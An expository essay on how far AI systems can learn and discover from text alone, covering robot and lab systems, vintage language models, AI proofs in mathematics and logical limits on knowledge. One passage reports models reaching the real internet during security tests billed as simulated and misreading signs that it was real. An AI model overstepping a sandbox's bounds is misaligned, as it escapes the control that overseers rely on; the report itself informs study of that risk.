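An older system shows more clearly what a robot can and can't learn from text and pictures. In 2023 Google DeepMind made RT-2 by taking models trained on text and pictures from the web and training them further on robot data. People had recorded most of the robot data over 17 months by steering 13 robots through about 130,000 demonstrations of tasks such as picking up a can or opening a drawer. When asked for something to use as an improvised hammer, a robot running RT-2 picked up a rock, although no demonstration had covered this. It had learned from the web data that a rock can serve as a hammer. But the researchers found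 that the web data had not taught it any new movements. It could respond to new objects and instructions, but only with movements that the demonstrations had shown.

A system can need much less new data for laboratory work if machines already do the handling. Also in 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to a robot that dispenses and heats liquids. Their system, Coscientist, looked up two well-known reactions on the web, worked out the quantities and wrote the program for the robot. When it used a wrong command for the heating device, it consulted the manual and corrected the mistake. Chemical analysis showed that both reactions had produced the intended substances. GPT-4 needed no further training for this because chemists had published the procedures and engineers had already built a robot that could pipette, whereas the beginners in the biology trial had to pipette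 by hand.

Developers usually stop adjusting a model's network once they release it, so whatever it learns on a job lasts only as long as the conversation or its notes. Anthropic let an earlier model, Fable 5, keep files between sessions of a card game, so that it could later read what it had learned by playing. The files improved its play three times as much as they improved an older model's.

### Knowing which situation one is in

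Some knowledge isn't in any document. In 1977 the philosopher John Perry imagined a man with amnesia, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the library at Stanford University. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He could learn every fact about Rudolf Lingens and the building and still not know that he is Lingens or that he is on the sixth floor. He can't learn this from what he reads, because the words are the same for every reader on every floor.

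The instructions at the start of a task can describe where an AI agent is, but the same instructions could appear in an exercise or a real job, just as a "you are here" map is correct only on the wall it was made for. To find out whether the job is real, the agent has to look at its surroundings or act and see what happens.

But a system also has to interpret the evidence correctly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that several of its models had reached the real internet during security tests in which they had been told everything was simulated. According to the report, the models tended to discount or misread the signs that it was real. One checked for a long time and still reached the wrong conclusion at first.

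### Whether software counts as the world

These cases suggest that acting in software is a way of acting in the world. A computer is a physical object, and an agent that sends an email or deletes a file changes something other people may care about. But the feedback a robot gets in a simulation depends entirely on the assumptions of the simulation's programmers, including any mistakes, whereas a program on a real network or a robot on a real pavement can fail for reasons nobody anticipated.

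The table shows how far different kinds of practice provide the four advantages that an agent has over a reader.

| Practice | Choosing what to observe | Changing things | Correction | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with known answers | No | No | Right or wrong | Reasoning |
| Searching documents | Only what someone has written | No | Right or wrong | Searching |
| Writing and running programs | Yes | In software | Errors and test results | Programming |
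| Simulated robots | Yes | Under the simulator's rules | Includes the simulator's mistakes | Movement, if the simulator is accurate |
| Real robots and laboratories | Yes | Yes | From the physical world | Movement and handling |

The first row covers much of the practice that made models good at reasoning. That practice is still close to reading, because somebody already knew the answer to every problem. It adds skill, which the imagined reader might not need if it could reason perfectly from the start. The last row covers things that reasoning could not replace, such as finding out how slippery a particular pavement is.

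Practice in the physical world is also much slower. DeepSeek's model wrote 5.3 million solutions in a single training run. If each had been a day-long laboratory experiment, a thousand laboratories working without a break would have needed more than 14 years.

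## Whether a reader can discover what nobody has written

Laboratory work is slow, so it matters how much a system could discover just by thinking about what people have already published. Silver and Sutton expected a system trained on human text to add little to what people know. In 2026, researchers tested whether models that had read only old documents would anticipate later discoveries, mostly with poor results. But other AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics that year.

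### Einstein's theory from the documents of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026. According to the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), developers would train an AI system only on material from 1911 or earlier and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Hassabis thought current systems would fail and success was still a few years away.

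Such a system would be in much the same position as the imagined reader. It could have read what Einstein read, but none of the documents would contain the answer. Hassabis also doubted that reading is enough to develop scientific taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing. He thought people get it by doing research, and that machines would probably have to experiment too.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models would fail because they can't perform abduction, one of the three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Someone who knows that salt melts ice, and that a neighbour has salted the path, can deduce that the ice will melt. Someone who has seen ice melt on many salted paths can generalise that salt melts ice, which is induction. Someone who finds one bare path in an icy street can guess that a neighbour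 salted it, which is abduction. Scientists also use abduction when they invent a new rule to explain a surprising fact.

Zahavy, who works at DeepMind, thinks that language models generalise well and are quickly getting better at deduction. If someone supplied Einstein's physical assumptions, a modern model could plausibly derive the equations of general relativity. It might also avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, but he and Einstein dropped them because Grossmann wrongly concluded that they didn't agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak. But Zahavy claims that a model could not have come up with the assumptions, a step Einstein described as a jump from experience to axioms.

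One of Zahavy's reasons is that Newton's theory left almost no error to correct. The only known discrepancy was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun was shifting by 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicted. Mercury orbits the sun about 415 times a century, or about 538 million arcseconds, so the error was less than one part in ten million. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. Zahavy expects that a system trained to reduce its errors would also prefer adding a planet to changing the theory of space and time. He also cites the orbit study, in which a network predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without finding Newton's law.

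This reasoning applies better to a system that predicts how planets move than to one that predicts text. A language model trained up to 1911 would reduce its errors by predicting what physicists wrote, which included a good deal about the conflict between Newton's mechanics and the theory of light. Zahavy accepts that a model could find this contradiction by comparing publications, but he argues that finding it is different from knowing which new assumption would remove it.

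His other reason concerns the body. In 1907 Einstein realised that a man falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor accelerates towards them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that the physicist was in a genuine gravitational field. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this conclusion by comparing an imagined sensation with the remembered feeling of weight, which a language model doesn't have. Zahavy suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift.

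But Einstein had never been in a box speeding up through empty space, and the fact that all objects fall at the same rate had been in print since Galileo. A simulator that followed Newton's laws would also show the floor rising to meet the objects, so it would give a system no evidence against Newton. Einstein's new idea was to treat the two situations as the same. People today can understand this idea from a few sentences about the box, which shows that text can convey it, but not that a reader would have thought of it first.

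### Discoveries that needed no imagined fall

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, object that Max Planck made an equally large jump without imagining any sensation. In 1900 Planck was trying to explain how much energy a hot object radiates at each frequency. Classical physics gives every possible vibration of the radiation the same average energy, *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. Since there is no highest frequency, the total comes out infinite. Planck assumed instead that objects exchange energy in packets of size *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* is a new constant. The average energy of a vibration is then

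*hν* / (e^(*hν*/*kT*) − 1)

The average energy is about 0.95 *kT*, close to the classical value, when a packet is a tenth of *kT*, but only about 0.0005 *kT* when a packet is ten times *kT*. High frequencies therefore contribute almost nothing, and the total is finite.

Balani and Panda say that Planck gave up the classical assumption because he could not accept the infinite result it gave. They claim no expertise in history, and historians usually tell the story differently. Planck first found his formula by fitting it to new measurements from Berlin, then introduced the packets to derive it, and the infinite total became a famous problem only later. The usual version still counts against Zahavy's claim about the body, because nothing in it depends on a remembered or imagined feeling. But measurement matters more in this version than in Balani and Panda's. The decisive results came in the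 autumn of 1900, so someone who had read everything written by that spring would not have had them.

Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that current models can't make such a jump, but for a different reason. They argue that Planck could not ignore the error, whereas a language model uses the same amount of computing whether its next token is right or wrong. They have not tested whether giving errors greater consequences would help. Training already penalises errors by changing the network, so the argument applies at most to models that have stopped learning.

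They also describe a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only one. The physicist Richard Feynman later reached the same equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory and treating gravity as a force carried by a massless particle. So nobody has to imagine falling to derive general relativity. This doesn't show that a reader in 1911 could have done it, since quantum field theory did not exist yet and Feynman already knew which equations he was trying to reach.

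Some discoveries come from noticing that two things people have studied separately are the same. *Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a case in which a multimodal model received a figure from research on the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed that the central mathematics of this research was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map matter from the distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the equivalence. The two fields have no shared name for the structure that connects them, so a keyword search would have been of little use.

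Farmer offers this as one example of what is possible. He doesn't claim that models do it often, and he doesn't extend the claim to discoveries about causes and mechanisms. Still, a reader of everything should do best at this kind of discovery, because it has read the journals of both fields. Einstein's idea may even be a discovery of this kind, because it identified the mass that makes an object hard to push with the mass that gravity pulls on, which physicists had treated as distinct quantities.

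Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, turned part of the jump into puzzles that a program can mark. In the simplest, a hidden set lies between two sets of one element each. The hidden set must have at most three elements, and some operation on it must move at least one element, put everything back when repeated, and leave alone the element that the first set points to. The only solution is a set of three, in which one element stays put and the other two swap places, although the natural guess is a set of one.

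Fourteen models answered puzzles of this general kind. They gave the excluded guess once in 13,300 answers, and three of them together solved 159 of 162 problems in one main group. They did much better than the models in Zhang's imaginary worlds, which often returned to textbook physics. But the puzzles stated every constraint and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to decide which constraints a theory of gravity should satisfy. Shi and colleagues leave choosing the constraints to future work.

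### Models that have read only old documents

A modern model can't be used for Hassabis's test, because asking it to behave as if it knew nothing after some date doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes. Researchers therefore train vintage models, which are language models that learn only from text written before a chosen date.

The best known is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. That is about as much text as Harvard's digitised books contain, and less than 1% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test because general relativity was already in print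 by 1930, but researchers could test it on later work, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could write programs in Python, a modern programming language. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct answer was either one simple line or a small change to an example. For the most interesting one, Talkie saw a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the example and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that Talkie understood inverse functions. It may be, but with 100 attempts a model could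 also make a one-character change by luck.

They also measured how unpredictable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to Talkie. Unpredictability rose for events after 1930, was highest for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise must partly reflect new words and names as well as unexpected events. When someone asked whether there would be a second world war, Talkie's answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

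*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several vintage models by how well they predict text from before and after their cutoff dates. The scores are in bits per byte, and lower is better. A byte is roughly one letter. Talkie scored 1.14 on older text, which means it typically gave the correct next letter a probability of about 45%. For later text, the probability was about 33%.

| Model | Parameters | Last year of text | Earlier text | Later text |
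|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3.1 (modern) | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 |

Llama 3.1 also did about 40% worse on text from after its cutoff, so this difficulty isn't limited to models trained on old books. Of these models, TypewriterLM has the most suitable cutoff for Hassabis's test.

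In a project called Machina Mirabilis, the independent researcher Michael Hla tried to get GPT-1900, a model trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, to arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, summarises a report in *Nature* on the results. Hla described to the model physical observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment with the lift. In response to the photoelectric effect, the model once wrote that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses, which comes close to the idea of light quanta.

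Most of the other attempts failed. According to the newspaper, the model usually imitated the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related, and it didn't develop its occasional good ideas. The prompts also gave it a lot of help. Anyone describing the photoelectric effect to the model has already picked out one puzzling observation from thousands, and the lift thought experiment contains most of the jump that Zahavy says a model could not make.

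A failure by one of these models is weak evidence about reading in general, because they are so small. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 100 times as many parameters as Talkie. Talkie's training text was also in poor condition. Programs that turn scanned pages into text make many mistakes, and in controlled tests a model trained on their raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A model trained mostly on English text would also lack much of the German physics and mathematics that Einstein used.

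A success would also be hard to trust because later facts leak into the training text. A library may list a book under 1925 when its copy is a 1960 edition with a new preface. Talkie's developers filtered their collection for such text, but Talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If it described a later invention, they would have to rule out that its training text had mentioned it. They also used modern Claude models to train Talkie to hold conversations, which could have introduced modern ideas.

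Levine and colleagues planned to release a much larger model in the summer of 2026 and thought they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described Talkie as one of the largest vintage models. So nobody has yet given Hassabis's test to a model anywhere near as capable as the best modern ones.

### New mathematics from old axioms

Modern systems have done much better at discovery in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

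The same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science had assumed. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. The hypothesis was that even the best method needs at least *c*ⁿ steps for some fixed *c* greater than 1. The new method needs 2^o(*n*) steps, where o(*n*) grows more slowly than *n*. An internal model at Anthropic separately found the core of such a method, with no human input.

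These successes were part of a wider trend. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025. Only a fifth of the AI results on the top 300 problems were counterexamples to what people had guessed, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

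None of these proofs required a new observation. They used axioms, definitions and rules of inference that mathematicians had already published. Unlike an unrecorded birthday, the method for 3-SAT could be deduced from what was in print in 1991, just as it could in 2026, but nobody had worked it out.

Working out a proof is still very hard, but a proof checker helps by catching mistakes. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a step fails, the checker reports where, and the model can change that step and try again without waiting for a laboratory experiment. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model, rewarding it when the checker accepts its proof. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), Google DeepMind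 combined language models with Lean to solve nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years.

A proof checker, unlike a thermometer, gives no information about the world outside mathematics, and a reader who never made a mistake wouldn't need one. But real models make mistakes and learn from feedback on their own attempts. So although the results of 2026 show that the existing literature implied far more than anyone had noticed, they don't show that training on text alone is enough to discover new mathematics.

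Zahavy limits his argument to the physical sciences, and he could count all these proofs as deduction. But deduction doesn't adequately describe how anyone finds a long proof, because its rules allow an enormous number of next steps and don't identify the useful ones. A mathematician often has to invent an intermediate object that appears in neither the axioms nor the theorem. Science and Technology Daily reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the orbit study, saw a genuine conceptual advance in an AI's disproof in May of an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture. He thinks the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it built them from ideas already in the literature.

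Choosing what to prove is a different task from proving it. Mathematicians had already stated all the famous problems on djbinder's list, often decades earlier. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis says that settling a conjecture is not enough and that a new Einstein would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures. A proof checker is little help with this, since it accepts any correctly proved theorem, however dull.

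### When the missing piece is a measurement

A correct proof settles a mathematical question in any universe, but a consistent theory of physics may not describe ours. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) illustrates this with starlight passing close to the sun. General relativity predicts that the light bends by twice the angle of a Newtonian estimate. In 1916 a reader could have calculated both angles and found no mistake in either calculation. Only observations by Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues during the 1919 eclipse began to show which was right.

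OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory shows how little a proof may change in physics. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and in October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Yang and Mills had written down their kind of theory in 1954, and according to 4 gravitons, a physicist's blog, any physicist would have been happy with it. Mathematicians wanted a proof without the shortcuts and assumptions that physicists take. The proof settled a hard question, but physicists had already been using the theory for decades.

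Sometimes the measurement needed for a discovery is published years before anyone works out what it means. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared light travelling along two perpendicular paths. They expected the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, to cause a tiny difference, but they didn't find it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects moving through it become shorter, which would cancel the difference. In 1905 Einstein published special relativity, which doesn't need an ether. During those 18 years, a reader who could reason well enough might have worked out the theory before he did. Before 1887, the same reader would have had no reason to doubt that a careful enough experiment would detect the ether.

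Quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum theory, is harder for a reader because the evidence is missing. Physicists have developed string theory, loop quantum gravity and other candidates, but no experiment has shown which, if any, is right. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed another in an 83-page preprint written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports that the theory gives finite answers where calculations normally produce infinities, and agrees with Einstein's equations at low energies. Reactions were mixed. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt. Even if the mathematics is sound, agreement with Einstein's equations at low energies can't show that this theory is better than a rival that also agrees with them.

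A reader could still be very useful in such a field. It could work out where two theories make different predictions and which instrument could detect the difference, as Einstein did when he predicted the bending of starlight years before the eclipse. Someone or something then has to make the measurement. Researchers at Yale are studying how differently shaped laser pulses affect a rubidium atom, and they let Claude control the pulses and collect the data. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, an experiment of this kind can get through work in one night that would take a person a week.

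## Why no reader could know everything perfectly

An automated laboratory can supply measurements that the written record lacks, but some gaps would remain no matter how many measurements anyone made. Considering a reader that makes the best possible use of its text helps separate these gaps from the failings of real models. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described such a reader in the 1960s.

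### The best reader that theory allows

Solomonoff's reader considers every computer program that could have produced the text so far, including programs that make random choices. Short programs start with more weight than long ones, and each extra bit of length halves the weight. When a new symbol arrives, the reader multiplies each program's weight by the probability which that program gave to the symbol. Its own prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the probability that the reader gives to a text *x* as

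ξ(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(ν)) ν(*x*) / *Z*

Here ν(*x*) is the probability that a possible source ν gives to the text, *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that source, and *Z* makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a text starts as a row of 1s, and the reader considers only two programs that could have produced it. A 10-bit program prints 1 forever, and a 20-bit program prints ninety-nine 1s followed by nothing but 0s. The shorter program starts with 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. Both predict the first 99 symbols correctly, so this ratio doesn't change, and the reader gives a 0 in the hundredth place a probability of about 0.001. If a 0 appears there, the shorter program's weight falls to zero and the reader makes no more mistakes.

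The reader's total error is limited even if the text never ends:

total expected squared error ≤ *K*(μ) ln 2

The true source is μ, and the error at each symbol is the sum of the squared differences between the reader's probabilities and the true source's. In the example, the total error is about 2, below the limit of 20 ln 2, or about 14. Suppose the shortest program for the source of human writing were a gigabyte long. Over 33 trillion tokens, the number in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text, the reader's average error would be less than 0.0002 per token. The reader still couldn't predict a coin toss, but would learn to give heads a probability of one half. Hutter proved in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* that the reader's average number of wrong predictions approaches that of someone who knew the source from the start.

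Training a language model to predict many kinds of text pushes it towards a mixture of this sort, but Li and Teng show that a model close to the ideal reader may still predict some sources badly. If its total loss is η bits worse than the ideal reader's, its error on a particular source can be of the order of η × 2^*K*. For a 30-bit source and η = 0.01, that is about 10 million, compared with at most 21 for the ideal reader. The model can predict very badly after an unusual opening with little effect on its average loss, because such openings are so rare. The extra error is only of the order of η when averaged over all sources by their weights.

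Nobody can build the ideal reader, though. Calculating its weights exactly would require knowing which programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can determine this. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes the ideal as computable only in the limit. A computer could keep improving its approximation, but there would be no general way to tell how close it was.

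The reader could also predict text well without finding the truth. In the factory logbook, the pump may open the valve or the valve may start the pump, and both explanations give every entry the same probability, so new entries don't change their relative odds. If one explanation is three bits shorter, the reader will still consider it eight times as likely as the other after ten trillion entries, even if it is wrong.

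An engineer could find out by switching on the pump, but Solomonoff's reader can only take whatever text comes next. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* therefore describes his result as a solution to problems such as predicting sequences and classifying things. Marcus Hutter extended the idea to an agent called AIXI, which also chooses actions. AIXI can't be computed either. It also has no equally strong guarantee, because an agent may never try the action that would prove it wrong.

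### Truths about what nobody knows

Suppose a medieval farmer was born on a Tuesday, and nobody has ever known this or ever will. The American logician Frederic Fitch published a proof in 1963 that nobody could know a truth of the form "this is true and nobody ever knows it".

Write *p* for "the farmer was born on a Tuesday" and *Kp* for "somebody at some time knows that *p*". The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". If somebody knew the whole sentence, the following would hold:

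*K*(*p* ∧ ¬*Kp*) ⇒ *Kp* ∧ *K*¬*Kp* ⇒ *Kp* ∧ ¬*Kp*

The first step holds because anyone who knows two things together knows each of them. The second holds because people can only know what is true. Together they imply that somebody knows the farmer's birthday and nobody does, which is a contradiction. If a historian did discover the birthday, the sentence would be false, so the historian wouldn't know the sentence to be true either.

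The proof is a problem for philosophers who hold that people could in principle know any given truth, because it commits them to the absurd view that people already know, or will know, every truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) describes several replies and finds no consensus on whether or where the proof goes wrong.

Timothy Williamson pointed out that these philosophers could adopt intuitionistic logic, in which showing that a statement can't be false does not show that it is true. They could then accept that no truth is unknown without accepting that every truth is known. But they would still have to say that if nobody ever knows the farmer was born on a Tuesday, then the farmer wasn't. Dorothy Edgington suggested that somebody in a different possible situation could know what is true but unknown in the actual one. Williamson objected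 that it is unclear how that person could think about the actual situation in particular. Neil Tennant restricts the claim that truths are knowable to those that somebody could know without contradiction. Critics call this arbitrary, and Williamson constructed a similar paradox that he thinks the restriction doesn't block.

These replies mostly try to save a theory of truth, and Tennant's accepts that nobody could know Fitch's sentence. The proof starts from an unknown truth, so it doesn't rule out a being that knows everything. But if the imagined reader never learns some truth *p*, it can't know both that *p* is true and that it never learns *p*, although somebody else might. Every reader that misses one fact therefore also misses one that it could not have learned.

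### More truths than any set can hold

The American philosopher Patrick Grim argued that even a being with no such gaps could not know everything. In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, Grim (1988) supposes that there is a set of all truths. For each selection of truths from this set, there is a further truth about whether the selection includes, for example, the truth that salt melts ice. If there were only three truths, there would be eight possible selections, counting the empty one and the whole set, so there would have to be at least eight truths.

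Counting isn't enough when there are infinitely many truths, so Grim uses a theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor. Suppose every truth is paired with a different selection of truths, and no selection is left over. Some selection must then consist of exactly those truths that do not belong to the selection they are paired with. The truth paired with this selection would belong to it exactly when it didn't, which is impossible. So this selection has no partner, and there are always more selections than truths. But each selection gives rise to its own truth, so there must also be at least as many truths as selections. Grim concludes that there is no set of all truths, and therefore no such set for an all-knowing being to know.

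Alvin Plantinga accepted that there may be no set of all truths but denied that this matters, because the usual definition of omniscience, that a being knows *p* whenever *p* is true, doesn't mention sets. In *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993), Grim restated the argument using properties instead of sets. Plantinga replied that one of the properties it needs might not exist. He added that if the argument worked, nobody could say that everything is identical to itself, since that is also a claim about everything. Grim accepted that some laws of logic would have to be given up.

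Grim later became more cautious about his argument from Cantor. In *The Being That Knew Too Much*, he insists that his three other arguments against omniscience succeed but says this one has "a more complicated status".

A more modest argument in the 1988 paper applies directly to reading. Documents are finite strings of symbols, so one could list every possible document, shortest first. Cantor's theorem shows that nobody could list all the sets of whole numbers. Each set has its own truth about whether it contains 7, so there are more truths than sentences to state them, and even an infinite library could not contain them all. This argument doesn't assume that there is a set of all truths. Nobody would notice the missing truths, because nobody could ask the reader about a set that no phrase picks out.

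### What no proof and no program can settle

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no fixed set of axioms can prove every truth about whole numbers that people can write down. His theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check whether something is a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states the first theorem roughly as follows: if a formal system is consistent and allows a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, its language contains statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

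Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the system can't prove, for any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check. He used numbers as codes for sentences to write a statement about numbers that is true exactly when it has no proof in the system. If it had a proof, the system could also prove that this proof exists, which would contradict the statement. So in a consistent system the statement has no proof, and is therefore true. His second theorem is that such a system can't prove the usual arithmetical statement of its own consistency.

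One can always add the missing statement as an axiom, so neither theorem identifies a truth that is unprovable in every system. The enlarged system will have another gap, though. Some systems have no gaps, including Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. A reader could accept every axiom in print and still be unable to prove some statement about whole numbers. To go further, it would need a reason to believe a new axiom, and that reason could not be a proof from the old ones.

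In 1936, Alan Turing proved a related result, that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program called Checker could do this. A programmer could then write Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If Checker's answer is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is no, Contrary stops. Checker's answer would therefore be wrong when Contrary is given its own text.

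This limit applies even though the reader has the program's whole text, and running the program doesn't remove it. If the program stops after a week, the reader knows that it stops, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never. Turing's theorem shows that no single method works for every program, but it doesn't imply that any particular program is beyond analysis.

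The same difficulty occurs in physics. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) cites a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every quantum material with local interactions, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the energies above it. The proof concerns idealised materials of unlimited size, so it doesn't rule out finding the gap in an actual piece of metal.

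*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) summarises an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human minds can do mathematics that no machine can, because people can see that Gödel's statements are true. But a person can see this only if they know that the system is consistent, and they might have no way to know that about a system that captured everything they believe about mathematics. A machine can also prove that *if* a system is consistent, then its Gödel statement is true. The paper on physics similarly goes beyond its evidence when it states that non-algorithmic understanding can grasp undecidable truths. Turing's theorem limits algorithms, but it doesn't show that people have any other way to grasp such truths.

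*Provability of Consistency* (2026) makes a different criticism of the argument. It argues that the arithmetical statement in Gödel's second theorem is stronger than consistency requires, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a sense closer to the one the mathematician David Hilbert had in mind. If so, Lucas and Penrose were wrong to treat the second theorem as a limitation that applies only to machines.

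### A question that no predictor can answer

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything in nature, and could calculate the whole future from them. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert showed that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it was predicting.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, describes any device that predicts, observes or remembers by how someone sets it up, including the question they give it, and whether it answers yes or no. Both are facts about the universe, since the device is part of it. The device can infer a quantity if, for every possible value, some setup guarantees that it correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

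For every device, there is something it can't infer. Suppose a computer in a clockwork universe will display its answer at 11 o'clock. Consider all the states the universe could be in at noon if the display shows "yes" at 11, and only those. At 10, someone asks the computer whether the universe will be outside this group of states at noon. If the display shows "yes", the universe will be inside the group, so the answer is wrong. If it shows "no", the universe will be outside the group, so the answer is wrong again. More computing power wouldn't help, and neither would programming in the correct answer beforehand.

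Adding a second device doesn't fully solve the problem. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example in which someone asks Bob whether Alice is answering yes, and asks Alice whether Bob is answering no. They can't both be right. If they were, Bob answering yes would mean that Alice was answering yes, and therefore that Bob was answering no. Bob answering no would mean that Alice was answering no, and therefore that Bob was answering yes. In general, no two devices can infer each other if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up.

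Wolpert describes some of these proofs as almost trivial, and their scope is limited. The question a device can't answer is always about its own answer, and an outsider might easily answer that question. For any single quantity, some possible device can infer it. A reader could avoid being wrong by staying silent, but it would still fail to answer the question.

### Growing errors and missing shortcuts

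Practical forecasts usually fail for a simpler reason. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) gives the error after time *t* as at least

*C*ε*e*^(λ*t*)

where ε is the initial error, λ is the rate of growth and *C* is a constant. If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches Δ, it can last at most

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ / *C*ε)

Halving the initial error adds only (ln 2)/λ to this time, however small the error already was.

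Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, that the starting values are off by 0.1 degrees, and that the forecast is useless once it is off by 6.4 degrees. The forecast becomes useless after six doublings, or 12 days. Thermometers a thousand times as accurate would add about 20 days, and a million times as accurate, about 40. A forecast for a whole year would require starting values accurate to less than 10⁻⁵⁴ of a degree. In the real atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, so better thermometers would add even less time. Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from measuring a particle's exact position and momentum at the same time.

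Perfect measurements would not be enough to predict how some systems behave. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) explains that if a moving system can carry out any computation, asking where it ends up can be equivalent to asking whether a program stops. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) calls undecidability a more extreme kind of unpredictability than chaos because it remains when the starting conditions are known exactly. This again applies to idealised systems, whereas any real object has a limited size and lifetime.

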